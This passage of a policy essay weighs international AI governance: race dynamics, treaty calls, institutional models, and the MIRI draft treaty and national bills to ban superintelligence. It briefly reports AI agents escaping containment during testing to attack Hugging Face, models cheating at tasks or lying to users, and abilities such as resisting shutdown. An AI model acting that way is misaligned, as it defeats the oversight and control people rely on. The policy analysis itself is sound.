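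The competition argument thus works better for dangers in the middle range than for those in the most pessimistic forecasts. A government convinced that a rushed model would probably kill its own citizens has no reason to rush. A pessimist who wants to justify a treaty must therefore also argue that some government underestimates the danger. That is quite plausible, but such a government would also be the hardest to persuade to sign.

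Repetition can also remove the dilemma. If the two countries expect to face the same choice many times, each can threaten to rush in every later round if the other rushes once. With the numbers in the table, a country that rushes first then gains 1 now and loses 2 in every later round. If a payoff in the next round is worth *d* times the same payoff now, restraint holds when 2*d* / (1 − *d*) is at least 1, or when *d* is at least one third. Governments usually care about the future more than that. But the threat works only if each country can see what the other did and no single lead decides the contest permanently, and frontier AI may not meet either condition.

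Sometimes governments rush more because they fear falling behind than because they want to lead. Suppose leading gains a country only 0.5, while falling behind still loses it 2. Rushing against a careful rival now yields −0.5, so two careful countries have no reason to start rushing, but if both are already rushing, neither has a reason to stop alone. They would need reassurance more than punishment, and a forum where they showed each other their test results might be enough.

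The argument also has little bearing on rivals in the same country. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are all American, and Congress could end the race among them with one law. Competition doesn't always force companies to rush, either. Anthropic delayed its next training run even though no rule required it to. Chesterman and Hall see AI primarily as a problem between governments and private companies, which all states share, and less as a contest between East and West. If they are right, national laws could solve much of the problem.

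Their plan would start with a coalition of willing states, including Britain, France, India and Japan, so that the United States and China could not delay the whole process. This is sensible for gathering evidence and writing standards, but it does little for the competition argument, because the countries most involved in the race would be outside the coalition.

### Risk without a voice

In the game above, a third country would lose 2 if both rivals rushed, though it could neither gain a lead nor make a move of its own. Most countries are in this position. allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) reports that Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, complained in November that small states often have no chance to give their view of rules that affect them. Guterres said that 111 of the countries at the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July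 had never taken part in any discussion on AI.

When an interviewer asked, Mottley said that a developer should have to pay if its agent breaks into a Barbadian bank, and that her government needed a "kill switch" to shut off the developer's models in an emergency. She wanted the switch to be a condition of sale. It would stop Barbadians from using a model that had become dangerous, but not an agent on a foreign server from robbing the bank, so the duty to pay matters more in that case. Barbados has fewer than 300,000 people and can't win many concessions from a seller by itself, whereas the EU can. A common rule would give small buyers terms that only large ones can now demand.

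If an AI agency gave every state one vote, the majority could pass rules that the countries with frontier AI laboratories ignored. The IAEA, the UN's nuclear agency, handles this by reserving some of the 35 seats on its board for the countries most advanced in nuclear technology. An AI agency would probably need a similar arrangement, which would give a country such as Barbados less say than the leading AI countries but more than it has now.

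Countries without AI laboratories also want different things. Some see missing out on AI as the main danger, and would resist rules that made it more expensive or slower to arrive. A body that gave them a say might well spend more of its time on access to AI than on frontier safety.

### One set of tests or thirty

Testing whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon takes rare specialists and close access to the model. If thirty governments each ran their own tests, they would pay for the same work thirty times, and the developer would answer the same questions each time. Nobody seems to have published an estimate of how much common tests would save, but they would almost certainly save something where the danger is the same everywhere. National institutes already cooperate through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Chesterman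 and Hall want a permanent agency to host that work.

If every country relied on the same test, they would all share its blind spots. If one test misses a dangerous ability 20 percent of the time, three independent tests of the same quality would all miss it only 0.8 percent of the time, and further tests would add almost nothing. The gain would be smaller in practice because evaluators borrow each other's methods. Still, a common standard with several competent evaluators looks better than either a single global laboratory or a separate test in every country.

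Some tests have to be done locally, because no central laboratory could test models well in all the world's languages. Models perform worse, and can be less safe, in many languages, including African languages and Caribbean creoles. In November, the UN's scientific panel on AI highlighted the value of countries testing systems in their own languages, which shows where the systems fail.

### Do states already have a duty to regulate?

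Bryan Druzin, Anatole Boute and Michael Ramsden argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) that international law already obliges states to regulate AI because it might cause human extinction. They start from the right to life. Under the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a state must not only refrain from killing people but also take reasonable steps to protect them from foreseeable threats, including those that private companies create.

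Nobody can prove that AI threatens extinction, so the three scholars also invoke the precautionary principle, which holds that when harm could be serious or irreversible, scientific uncertainty does not justify delaying action. They regard it as a general principle of international law, which would make it apply well beyond the environmental treaties where it developed. If so, a state that waits for proof before regulating AI is failing to protect the right to life. This duty would begin earlier than the one Truby relies on, which depends largely on what a state knows about harm coming from its territory.

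The weakest step in the argument is its reliance on the precautionary principle, whose legal status is unsettled. In 1998 the World Trade Organization's appeal body declined to decide whether it was a general principle. In 2011 the seabed chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea saw only a trend towards making it customary law. The International Court of Justice went further in its 2025 opinion on climate change and treated precaution as a guide to how much care states owe one another. All of these cases concerned health or the environment. The court could also rely on a large body of agreed science about climate change, whereas experts disagree widely about whether AI could cause extinction.

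Even if the argument succeeds, it would establish only that states must act, not which measures they must take. A government could reply that a law on incident reports was enough. China has signed the Covenant but never ratified it, and the United States has long maintained that its duties under the Covenant end at its borders. The argument is most useful to judges and campaigners in other countries who want their governments to act. It does not create an international body or give authority to an existing one.

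### What governments and companies have signed

Four texts now call for common rules, and none of them is legally binding.

| Text | Backers | Who is supposed to act | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global Call for AI Red Lines, September 2025 | More than 300 prominent people and 90 organisations | Governments | End of 2026 |
| Norway–Finland call, 21 September 2026 | 20 states and the European Commission at launch; 32 states by 20 November | Companies, governments, UN members | None |
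| Paris Call, 9 November 2026 | Leaders of 6 states and 10 companies on the day; 18 national leaders and 11 AI leaders two weeks later | The signatories | None |
| Bridgetown request, 23 November 2026 | Guterres and Barbados | UN members | One year |

*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), the Norway–Finland text, makes three demands. Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluators who have enough access to judge the risks. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and help every region obtain expertise. UN members should "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when models cross capability thresholds. Norwegian prime minister Jonas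 Gahr Støre compared the proposed institution to the IAEA (News, *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development*, 2026).

Only governments can turn companies' promises to test their models into legal requirements, and the signatories did not commit to passing such laws. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that they also did not say which thresholds would trigger a meeting. Requiring tests before deployment would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because the agents escaped during such a test. A useful rule would have to specify how securely developers must contain models during testing.

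The call's main achievement so far is that it gained twelve states in two months. Neither the United States nor China had signed at launch, nor had Britain, France, Japan or India, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026). *Inteligența Artificială a devenit o prioritate de politică externă și de securitate* (Calea Europeană, 2026) reports that leaders from 31 countries met online on 28 October and that experts from interested states are now to study possible international mechanisms. The Berlin campaign group AlgorithmWatch objected that a worldwide agreement would take years to negotiate while companies carried on, as reported in *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* (cash.ch).

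Companies joined governments in the Paris Call for AI Security, which President Emmanuel Macron organised. The first signatories included the leaders of France, Canada and Bahrain and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI, according to Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026). Google and Meta had not signed when BetaKit published *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*.

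The Paris commitments are more specific than the Norwegian and Finnish demands. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) describes them in the most detail. Developers promised to publish what they know about their models' abilities and risks, help qualified outsiders evaluate the models, and build ways to interrupt them. Governments promised to clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, including across borders. They also plan to open confidential channels for whistleblowers. The signatories will develop a common framework for evaluating misuse and loss of control, and put non-sensitive results in a public repository. They will also study a dedicated mechanism for international cooperation, which could be the start of an agency.

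Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) points out that the official French summary gave no timetable and no penalties. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, who took part in the meeting, stressed that states could choose different ways of supervising models. Macron has since suggested a way to give the promises force, arguing in a video message to the Bridgetown summit that companies should have to accept the Paris principles to gain access to markets. The EU could probably impose this condition through its own law, and few developers would want to lose European customers. The rule would again be weakest for models that a company keeps for itself.

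### Bridgetown and the red lines

More than 250 people attended the summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, on 23 November. Guterres called on states to begin discussing a common framework for managing AI risk, and Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he wanted it within a year. It would cover safety measures, testing, transparency and independent oversight of advanced models. He also wanted countries to share reports of near misses as well as serious incidents, which would help because current laws mostly apply only after harm occurs.

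Each state would still make its own rules, and the framework would aim to make them compatible. The hosts' closing statement, the Bridgetown Call to Action, mainly urges governments, companies and foundations to invest in AI capacity in poorer countries. Guterres hopes a new fund for this will attract about $3 billion in initial pledges, but the statement names no donors, according to the Berliner Zeitung. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to get the framework agreed. The main opportunities in 2027 are the second Global Dialogue in New York in May, a Swiss summit in June and the G20 summit in Manchester in December, which falls after Guterres's deadline.

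The Global Call for AI Red Lines proposes prohibitions rather than a general framework. Its signatories want governments to agree by the end of 2026 on which AI uses and behaviours to ban everywhere, with robust enforcement. The campaign gives examples, including mass surveillance and letting AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons, but it does not endorse any particular red line and leaves the definitions to scientists and diplomats.

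That openness helped the campaign attract an unusual mix of supporters, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Anthropic's head of information security, the Chinese developer Z.ai and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. It also left the hardest negotiation for later. A ban on AI control of nuclear launches is fairly easy to state, and the United States and China have already endorsed the principle, but a ban on models that deceive or escape their developers would need a test that both countries trusted. No agreement is in sight with less than a month until the campaign's deadline, and Guterres's request for a much looser framework by November 2027 suggests that governments will miss that deadline.

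### What the companies propose

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called for a "simple framework" in the Financial Times in July. Chesterman and Hall describe his plan as an American-led forum of governments, independent technical experts and others. They think it would be better than leaving every country to improvise, but object that he does not mention the UN. As they describe it, the forum would bind no one and would not guarantee Barbados a seat. It might still help in the version of the game where countries rush out of fear, if the rival they fear took part.

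Dario Amodei of Anthropic made a broader proposal in his 12 September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He called for outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination among companies on how fast they advance, and cooperation among governments. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for other companies, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. The Straits Times reported that Altman and Elon Musk also joined the call for a slower pace.

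The exchange shows that one leading company will sometimes match another's restraint, at least when neither loses its lead by doing so. Agreeing to slow down is harder, because competitors who do so together could break antitrust law, which exists partly to stop companies from limiting what they produce. They would need a government's permission and a way to check that the others were complying. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI can solve that problem on its own, and this is probably the best argument for a public body that the companies themselves have given.

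### What the UN already has

The General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue in August 2025. It appointed the panel's 40 members in February 2026, with the United States voting against. The members review existing research and report on it without recommending policy. They prepared a preliminary report for the first Global Dialogue, which met in Geneva in July. The panel published its first thematic brief on 21 September and another, on building AI capacity, just before the Bridgetown summit.

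This is a quick start by UN standards. Guterres has encouraged experts from the laboratories to work with the panel, but it can't require companies to hand over anything, and they hold much of the best evidence about frontier models. The Global Dialogue gives every country a chance to speak but has no power to adopt rules. Neither body could carry out the tests or verification that the Norway–Finland signatories want.

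### Which institution to copy

People who propose an AI agency usually compare it to one of three models. The IAEA promotes peaceful nuclear technology and inspects nuclear material. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) summarises climate science for governments. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) sets minimum standards, and national regulators apply them.

| Function | IAEA | IPCC | Civil aviation | What frontier AI would need |
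|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Data from members and its own inspections | Reviews of published research | Accident and safety data | Frequent reviews that include companies' unpublished results |
| Standards | Safety standards, mostly advisory | None | Minimum standards; states must declare any departures | Standards for testing, security and containment |
| Approval | Left to national regulators | None | National regulators certify aircraft, and other states normally accept this | Approval before risky internal use as well as before release |
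| Checks | Inspectors account for nuclear material | None | Audits of national regulators | Checks on a small number of developers and data centres |
| Response to a breach | The board can report a state to the Security Council | None | States can ban unsafe airlines or aircraft | Pressure that works on the countries hosting the developers |

A United Nations University paper argued in 2023 that governments could not simply copy any existing body for AI. Events in the three years since have mostly supported that argument. The IPCC took from 2015 to 2023 to produce its last full set of reports, and a review of AI on that schedule would describe models that nobody still used. The UN's AI panel has already improved on this by publishing short briefs.

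The IAEA comparison is the most popular and probably the most misleading. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, inspection is compulsory for states that have given up nuclear weapons, while the five recognised nuclear powers accept it only as far as they choose. An AI agency would have to do the reverse and impose its strictest duties on the countries that already have the dangerous technology. Inspectors can also find out whether plutonium is missing by weighing what remains, but no similar check would reveal the theft of a model's weights, because copying them leaves the original intact.

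Civil aviation is a more useful model. An airline that wants to land abroad needs a home regulator that other countries trust, even though ICAO itself can't ground an airliner. Under a similar system for AI, the United States would test American models to a common standard, and other countries would accept the results as long as they trusted the tests. Barbados could rely on those results without building its own laboratory, and the United States would not have to let a UN agency into American laboratories.

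The Boeing 737 MAX tested that arrangement. The American regulator had certified the aircraft after leaving much of the work to Boeing employees, and other countries accepted the certificate. Two crashes then killed 346 people. China grounded the aircraft the day after the second crash, in March 2019, and Europe followed a day later, before the United States did. Other countries had trusted the home regulator too much, but they could protect themselves quickly by grounding the aircraft. An AI version would need to give countries the same freedom to withdraw trust. It would also need more outside scrutiny of the original tests, because an agent running on a foreign server is much harder to keep out of a country than an aircraft.

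## The case for a treaty that prohibits superintelligence

Regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX after its second crash and let it fly again once Boeing had fixed it. People who want to prohibit superintelligence think that humanity would get no second attempt of this kind. Their argument has four premises:

1. Leading AI companies are trying to build superintelligence.
2. Nobody knows how to control such a system.
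3. A single loss of control could be irreversible, and could even end in human extinction.
4. A superintelligence built in one country would endanger all the others.

They conclude that governments should stop anyone from building superintelligence until experts know how to control it.

### Which premises are in dispute

Few people dispute that AI companies are trying to build superintelligence, because the companies say so themselves. Andrea Miotti, the founder of the campaign group ControlAI, pointed out in an essay for Persuasion in June 2026 that Sam Altman calls OpenAI a superintelligence research company "before anything else". There is more dispute about whether the companies can succeed. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner, has long argued that language models will not lead to human-level intelligence. If he is right, a prohibition is less urgent, and the proposed limits would also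 stop work that could never have produced a superintelligence.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2026), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives the main technical reason for the second premise. MIRI is a Californian nonprofit that has studied the dangers of superintelligence for about two decades. A model's behaviour comes from an automated training process that adjusts hundreds of billions of numbers or more, not from code that engineers write line by line. Nobody can say with certainty why the resulting model made a choice or how it would act in an unfamiliar situation. Developers have yet to solve even much easier problems. Users can still trick models into ignoring their safeguards, and models sometimes cheat at tasks or lie to their users.

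Some developers hope to solve the problem with AI itself. Anthropic wants AI systems to do much of the research on alignment, the problem of making a system pursue the goals its makers intend, and OpenAI once had a team with the same aim. The MIRI researchers doubt that this will work, because any system capable of solving the problem may already be too dangerous to trust. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject the premise more completely in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), where they argue that people can keep control of AI without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. The second premise is well supported as a description of the present, but nobody can show that the problem will still be unsolved when a superintelligence becomes possible.

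Experts disagree most about the third premise. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38 percent of respondents at leading AI conferences saw at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task, while most put the chance lower. Yoshua Bengio, another Turing Award winner, said 20 percent that year, and Amodei has said 10 to 25 percent. The MIRI researchers consider even 10 percent unacceptable, since nuclear regulators demand strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI believe that superintelligence built with today's methods would kill everyone, but a reader can accept this argument without sharing that belief.

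The fourth premise explains why supporters want a treaty and not just national laws. The MIRI team estimates that an American pause would gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a deal between the United States and China that ignored everyone else might gain a couple of years. But the fourth premise supports prohibition only if the second premise is also true. Anyone who thinks the right developer could control a superintelligence may conclude that this developer should build it first. Amodei took roughly this view in 2024, when he wrote that democracies should build a lead in AI and use it to keep rivals behind.

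### Why slowing down or testing might not be enough

A further premise, that nothing milder would work, connects the four to a ban. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, Miotti objected in September to AI executives' calls to pace development. He argued that if nobody can control a superintelligence, reaching it more slowly does nothing to remove the danger.

A different weakness of testing is that a developer has to build a model before testing it, and no reliable method predicts what a model will be able to do before it is trained. If the model is dangerous, governments have to control every use of every copy, which is harder than preventing one training run. Control can also fail during testing, which is when the attack on Hugging Face began. On this view, licensing would not help much, because regulators don't know how to align a superintelligence any better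 than the companies do. Societies also can't count on building defences in time. The MIRI researchers give biological weapons as a possible example of an attack that takes far fewer resources to carry out than to stop.

Pacing and prohibition are closer than their advocates suggest. Developers who slowed down enough to wait for proof of safety before each major step would in effect be under a conditional ban. The main disagreement is over whether work should eventually resume without that proof, as most pacing plans allow and a prohibition does not.

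### What the MIRI draft would prohibit

The longer 2025 version of *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* contains a complete draft treaty in fifteen articles. The numbers in the draft are best guesses for negotiators to revise.

The United States and China would be the first members of the Executive Council, which could later admit other powers. The Council would decide by consensus, and each member could veto decisions of the treaty's technical body. Other states that joined would have no vote on the Council, and states that stayed out could not normally buy AI chips from treaty members. Taiwan, where one company makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, could declare itself bound without formally joining, as it has done with the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

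Each party would promise not to develop or deploy superintelligence and to stop anyone on its territory from doing so. Because nobody knows exactly where the danger begins, the draft limits the computation used in training, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps a chip performs.

| Training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| Above 10²² and up to 10²⁴ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must approve the run in advance, and it may use only listed techniques |
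| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |
| Further training of a model built before the treaty, above 10²³ FLOP | Prohibited |

The draft contains a small emergency power. The head of the technical body could tighten these limits at once if waiting posed a security risk, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it.

Parties would also have to stop some research, because better methods let developers build an equally capable model with less computing power. The restrictions would cover more efficient ways of training general-purpose models, methods for spreading training across many small sites, and work on faster AI chips. Parties could not fund, teach or publish prohibited research. This would be an extraordinary limit on science, and Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea. They cite precedents in American law, which since 1946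 has treated some nuclear weapons information as secret from the moment anyone creates it.

Much would remain legal under the treaty. People could still use AI models that existed when it began, and companies could keep their data centres, subject to inspection. Research on specific applications such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery and climate modelling could continue. The technical body could also exempt training above the ceiling for purposes it considered safe, including medical technology and self-driving vehicles.

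The draft permits existing models partly because, in August 2025, they did not seem able to contribute much to building a superintelligence. Sanders and Casar now say that AI models can automate research into smarter AI, according to Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. If they are right, a treaty based on the 2025 draft would leave this dangerous use of existing models largely legal, and drafters would have to restrict what existing models may do as well as the training of new ones.

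### Enforcement and the way out

A state that suspected a violation would first ask for an explanation, which the other state would have to give within five days. If the Council found a violation, it could call for sanctions or demand that the offender give up AI hardware. As a last resort, any party with credible evidence could take what the draft calls Protective Actions: sabotage by cyberattack, seizure of chips, or military strikes on the hardware. These actions could also target states outside the treaty. Other parties would agree not to retaliate, and the Council would review each action afterwards.

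The arrangement has the same flaw as the Security Council, because the United States and China could each block a finding against itself. The only remedy left against either would be action by the other, and both have nuclear weapons. The legal basis is also weak. The draft relies on Article 51 of the UN Charter, which preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and most lawyers would find it hard to argue that a training run is an armed attack. Parties could perhaps consent in advance to measures on their own territory, but a treaty cannot take away the rights of a state that never joined it.

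The draft also makes it very hard to leave the treaty, especially for a country with a large AI industry. A state would have to give twelve months' notice and, during that time, surrender or disable its larger chip clusters and chip-making equipment. If it resumed dangerous work after leaving, it would still face Protective Actions.

The halt would last until AI development was no longer catastrophically dangerous. The MIRI researchers suggest that before lifting it, governments might require an alignment field with a record of solving problems over several years, expert agreement that its methods would work on a superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and a single cautious project under worldwide monitoring. They leave the details open and think the halt could last for decades. Since the treaty would have no end date and the Council would act by consensus, either the United States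 or China could keep the ban in force even if everyone else thought the conditions had been met. The researchers concede that governments may one day have to weigh the risk of a secret project against the risk of ending the treaty and building superintelligence themselves.

They do not expect states to sign all this at once. One path they sketch starts with a joint American and Chinese declaration and a promise not to be the first to launch AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The two countries would then notify each other of major training runs, and negotiate limits only later.

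### How low the ceiling is

A limit of 10²⁴ FLOP is far below what leading developers use. The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train GPT-4, released in 2023, and that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ for Grok 4 in 2025. These figures are about 20 and 500 times the limit. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that already exceeded it in mid-2025. They set the limit low so that some progress in training methods would not immediately make legal models dangerous.

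The draft would let people keep small groups of chips unregistered, up to the computing power of 16 H100s. The H100 is an Nvidia chip for AI, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. Each can perform 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations a second with 16-bit numbers. In practice chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so suppose they run at 40 percent of that speed. The time to reach the ceiling is then

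10²⁴ / (16 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4) ≈ 1.6 × 10⁸ seconds,

or about five years. The draft's own calculation uses 8-bit numbers, which double the speed, and 50 percent use, and gives two years.

| Amount of training | FLOP | 16 H100s, 16-bit, 40% use | 16 H100s, 8-bit, 50% use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring begins | 10²² | 18 days | 7 days |
| Ceiling for further training of older models | 10²³ | 6 months | 10 weeks |
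| Ceiling for new models | 10²⁴ | 5 years | 2 years |
| DeepSeek-R1 (estimate) | 4 × 10²⁴ | 20 years | 8 years |
| GPT-4 (estimate) | 2 × 10²⁵ | 100 years | 40 years |
| Grok 4 (estimate) | 5 × 10²⁶ | 2,500 years | 1,000 years |

Someone with one small hidden cluster could not realistically build a frontier model from scratch with 2025 methods. The second row is more worrying, because anyone can download models whose developers have published the weights, and in ten weeks to six months the same cluster could give one of them more extra training than the treaty allows. The ceiling is therefore better at preventing people from building new models than from modifying already public ones.

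### From an open letter to two bills

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, brought the demand for a prohibition to a wide public by publishing its *Statement on Superintelligence*. The statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence that governments should lift only once scientists broadly agree that the work can be done safely and under control, and the public strongly supports it. It does not specify who would judge whether either condition is met. In March 2023 the institute had asked developers to pause for six months, but none of the leading developers did.

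Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) lists Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former adviser, among the signatories. Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser, and Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, also signed. The statement has since gathered more than 71,000 signatures. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, reports that 64 percent of people in the organisers' poll agreed with the statement's position, while 5 percent supported the status quo. Polls on unfamiliar subjects depend heavily on wording, and this one came from campaigners, but wording alone is unlikely to explain so wide a gap.

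ControlAI has tried to turn such support into law. Sobel, the Labour MP behind the British kill-switch amendment, wrote in 2026 that more than 125 parliamentarians supported its campaign, and Miotti counted over 150 supporters among lawmakers in Britain and Canada. These figures overstate support for a ban, because the campaign's statement was a call for binding regulation of the most powerful systems. In September, more than 70 British parliamentarians supported a ban more directly when they urged Prime Minister Andy Burnham to adopt ControlAI's bill and prohibit superintelligence.

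Sobel had introduced that bill, the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, on 8 September. ControlAI's draft, *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, would make it a crime to develop a superintelligence intentionally or recklessly, with a maximum sentence of life in prison. Companies could face penalties of up to £18 million or 10 percent of their worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. Courts would order the destruction of the models and hardware involved. Good intentions would be no defence, and the ban would also apply to the government. According to Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, ministers would have to seek a worldwide ban too. MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026) notes that, as a private member's bill, it has little chance without government backing.

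In the United States, Sanders and Casar published their full bill on 23 September. Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports that a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would have to approve advanced systems before companies deployed them. The department would also supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, such as resisting shutdown, and the destruction of any superintelligence. The maximum prison term would be 20 years, which Sanders's office compares to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the bill in a personal capacity, but it has made no visible progress in the Republican Congress.

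The day before the bill appeared, Trump told the UN General Assembly that "we will only encourage superintelligence", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. He uses "super intelligence" as a name for all AI, so he may have been rejecting limits on AI in general without having considered this ban. Vice President J.D. Vance has told AI companies to stop if they are "building Frankenstein".

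Supporters also disagree about the form of an international ban. The MIRI draft gives China an equal share of control. Miotti would start with a coalition of strong countries that ban superintelligence at home and use the West's control of the chip supply to deter everyone else. He does not want a global regulator. His version could start sooner, but China would have less reason to obey rules it had no part in writing.

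In *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, Lord Hunt, a former Labour minister, wants Britain to lead the negotiations. He points to the Chemical Weapons Convention and the nuclear agreements of the 1980s as proof that rivals can agree on dangerous technology. The MIRI researchers offer a closer precedent, the 1995 protocol that banned blinding laser weapons before armies had used them widely. But governments gave up little by banning them, because nobody expected blinding lasers to cure diseases or earn trillions of dollars.

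### Can a law define superintelligence?

Critics say a ban is unworkable because nobody can define what it would prohibit. The texts so far lend them some support, since each defines superintelligence differently. The MIRI draft defines it as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. ControlAI's bill defines it as an AI that can seriously damage British security by overpowering or evading the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. On 3 September, Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* included systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, which might have covered some existing models. Within three weeks, the wording changed to require that a system exceed people in most domains or be capable of destroying or disempowering humanity.

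All these definitions describe what a finished system could do. A court could apply them with confidence only after someone had built the system, by which time the ban would have failed.

Drafters can avoid this problem by attaching duties to something inspectors can observe earlier. The MIRI draft presumes that unauthorised training above its limits aims at superintelligence, so inspectors only have to count operations, not recognise a superintelligence. The United States and the Soviet Union similarly agreed in 1974 to cap underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. ControlAI's bill uses warning signs instead. It would restrict improvements in four "precursor skills": hacking, manipulating people, acquiring money and developing dangerous technology. It would also ban automated AI research.

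A law can work without a perfect definition of superintelligence, but it will then prohibit much more than superintelligence. A limit on training compute is easy to apply, but it treats harmless and dangerous models alike if they took the same amount of computing to train. The British test is more closely tied to the danger but much harder to apply. A model that gets better at writing software usually gets better at finding flaws in it too, and under ControlAI's draft, a material improvement in hacking ability would create a presumption that the developer had taken a substantial risk. With a life sentence possible, many companies would stop developing general-purpose models in Britain. Some supporters would welcome that result, but they should defend it openly, because it goes well beyond a ban on superintelligence.

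### What a halt would cost

ControlAI argues that most of the benefits of AI would survive. Its campaign statement, quoted in California Insider, says that specialised systems for science and medicine "boost growth, innovation, and public services". Hunt likewise thinks that Britain need not sacrifice growth. They are partly right, since the MIRI draft protects specialised research and leaves existing models in use. But general-purpose models help scientists in many fields at once, and future ones might help far more. Scher and colleagues are franker than the campaigners, accepting that their treaty would give up beneficial abilities, impose costs on industry and financial markets, and surrender the American lead.

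A rough calculation shows how much a halt would have to reduce the risk of extinction to save lives overall. About 60 million people die each year, out of a world population of about 8.2 billion. On the extreme assumption that a safe superintelligence would otherwise arrive immediately and prevent every death, a ten-year halt would lead to 600 million deaths, or about 7 percent of everyone alive. To break even, the halt would have to cut the risk of extinction by about 7 percentage points. If superintelligence would prevent only one death in ten, a reduction of 0.7 points would be enough. For a thirty-year halt, the figures are 22 points and 2.2 points.

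This leaves out all benefits other than longer life, as well as the interests of future generations, which strengthen the case for caution. Still, it shows why people who agree on the level of danger can disagree about the treaty. Someone who puts the risk at 10 percent and expects moderate medical gains should favour a halt if it would remove most of the risk. Someone who expects superintelligence to end disease has reason to accept a halt of ten years but not thirty. The length of the halt therefore matters a great deal, but the MIRI draft does not specify it.

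### The jump after a pause

A pause might also make the eventual danger worse. If companies kept buying chips and scientists kept improving their methods while large training runs were illegal, the first developer to train after the ban ended could build a system far more capable than any that people had experience with. Gradual progress at least lets engineers find faults in weaker systems first.

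This is a strong objection to a ban that covers only training. If the world's stock of AI chips doubled every year, a ten-year halt would end with about a thousand times as much computing power as it began with. Under the MIRI draft, the Council could limit the number of AI chips made each year to roughly what is needed to replace old ones, and the research restrictions would slow improvements in chips and training methods. When conditions allowed, a single monitored project could advance in steps.

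The chips that already exist are harder to deal with. By the draft's assumptions, a data centre with 100,000 H100s could reach the treaty's ceiling in under three hours and match the estimated compute used to train Grok 4 in about two months. A government that broke the treaty could therefore quickly overtake those that obeyed it. Scher and colleagues considered shutting down existing chips and the factories that make them, after which a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. They decided against it because they wanted to preserve the benefits of current AI and believe inspectors could track the chips and check how they are used.

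## The case against binding global rules

Opponents of binding global rules do not want to lose the benefits of future AI, and many reject rules much milder than a ban, but they agree on little else. A president who wants to win a race against China and a Berlin campaigner who wants AI executives to face prison both think a treaty is the wrong answer, though a reply that satisfied one would not satisfy the other.

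### National advantage and sovereignty

The US government has rejected global AI rules in almost the same words for more than a year. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House technology adviser, told a UN debate that "we totally reject all efforts by international bodies" to control AI centrally, Axios (2025) reported. The United Nations' *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’* records the US argument that heavy regulation encourages centralisation, stifles innovation and makes it more likely that someone will use AI "for tyranny and conquest". Kratsios repeated the rejection in New Delhi in February, according to AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026).

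In June, Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, made a more positive case, urging governments to approach AI "through the lens of opportunity" (quoted in IANS, *US rejects global AI governance*, 2026). He measured a country's sovereignty by its ability to contribute to future breakthroughs, and wanted free-market economies to pursue them together.

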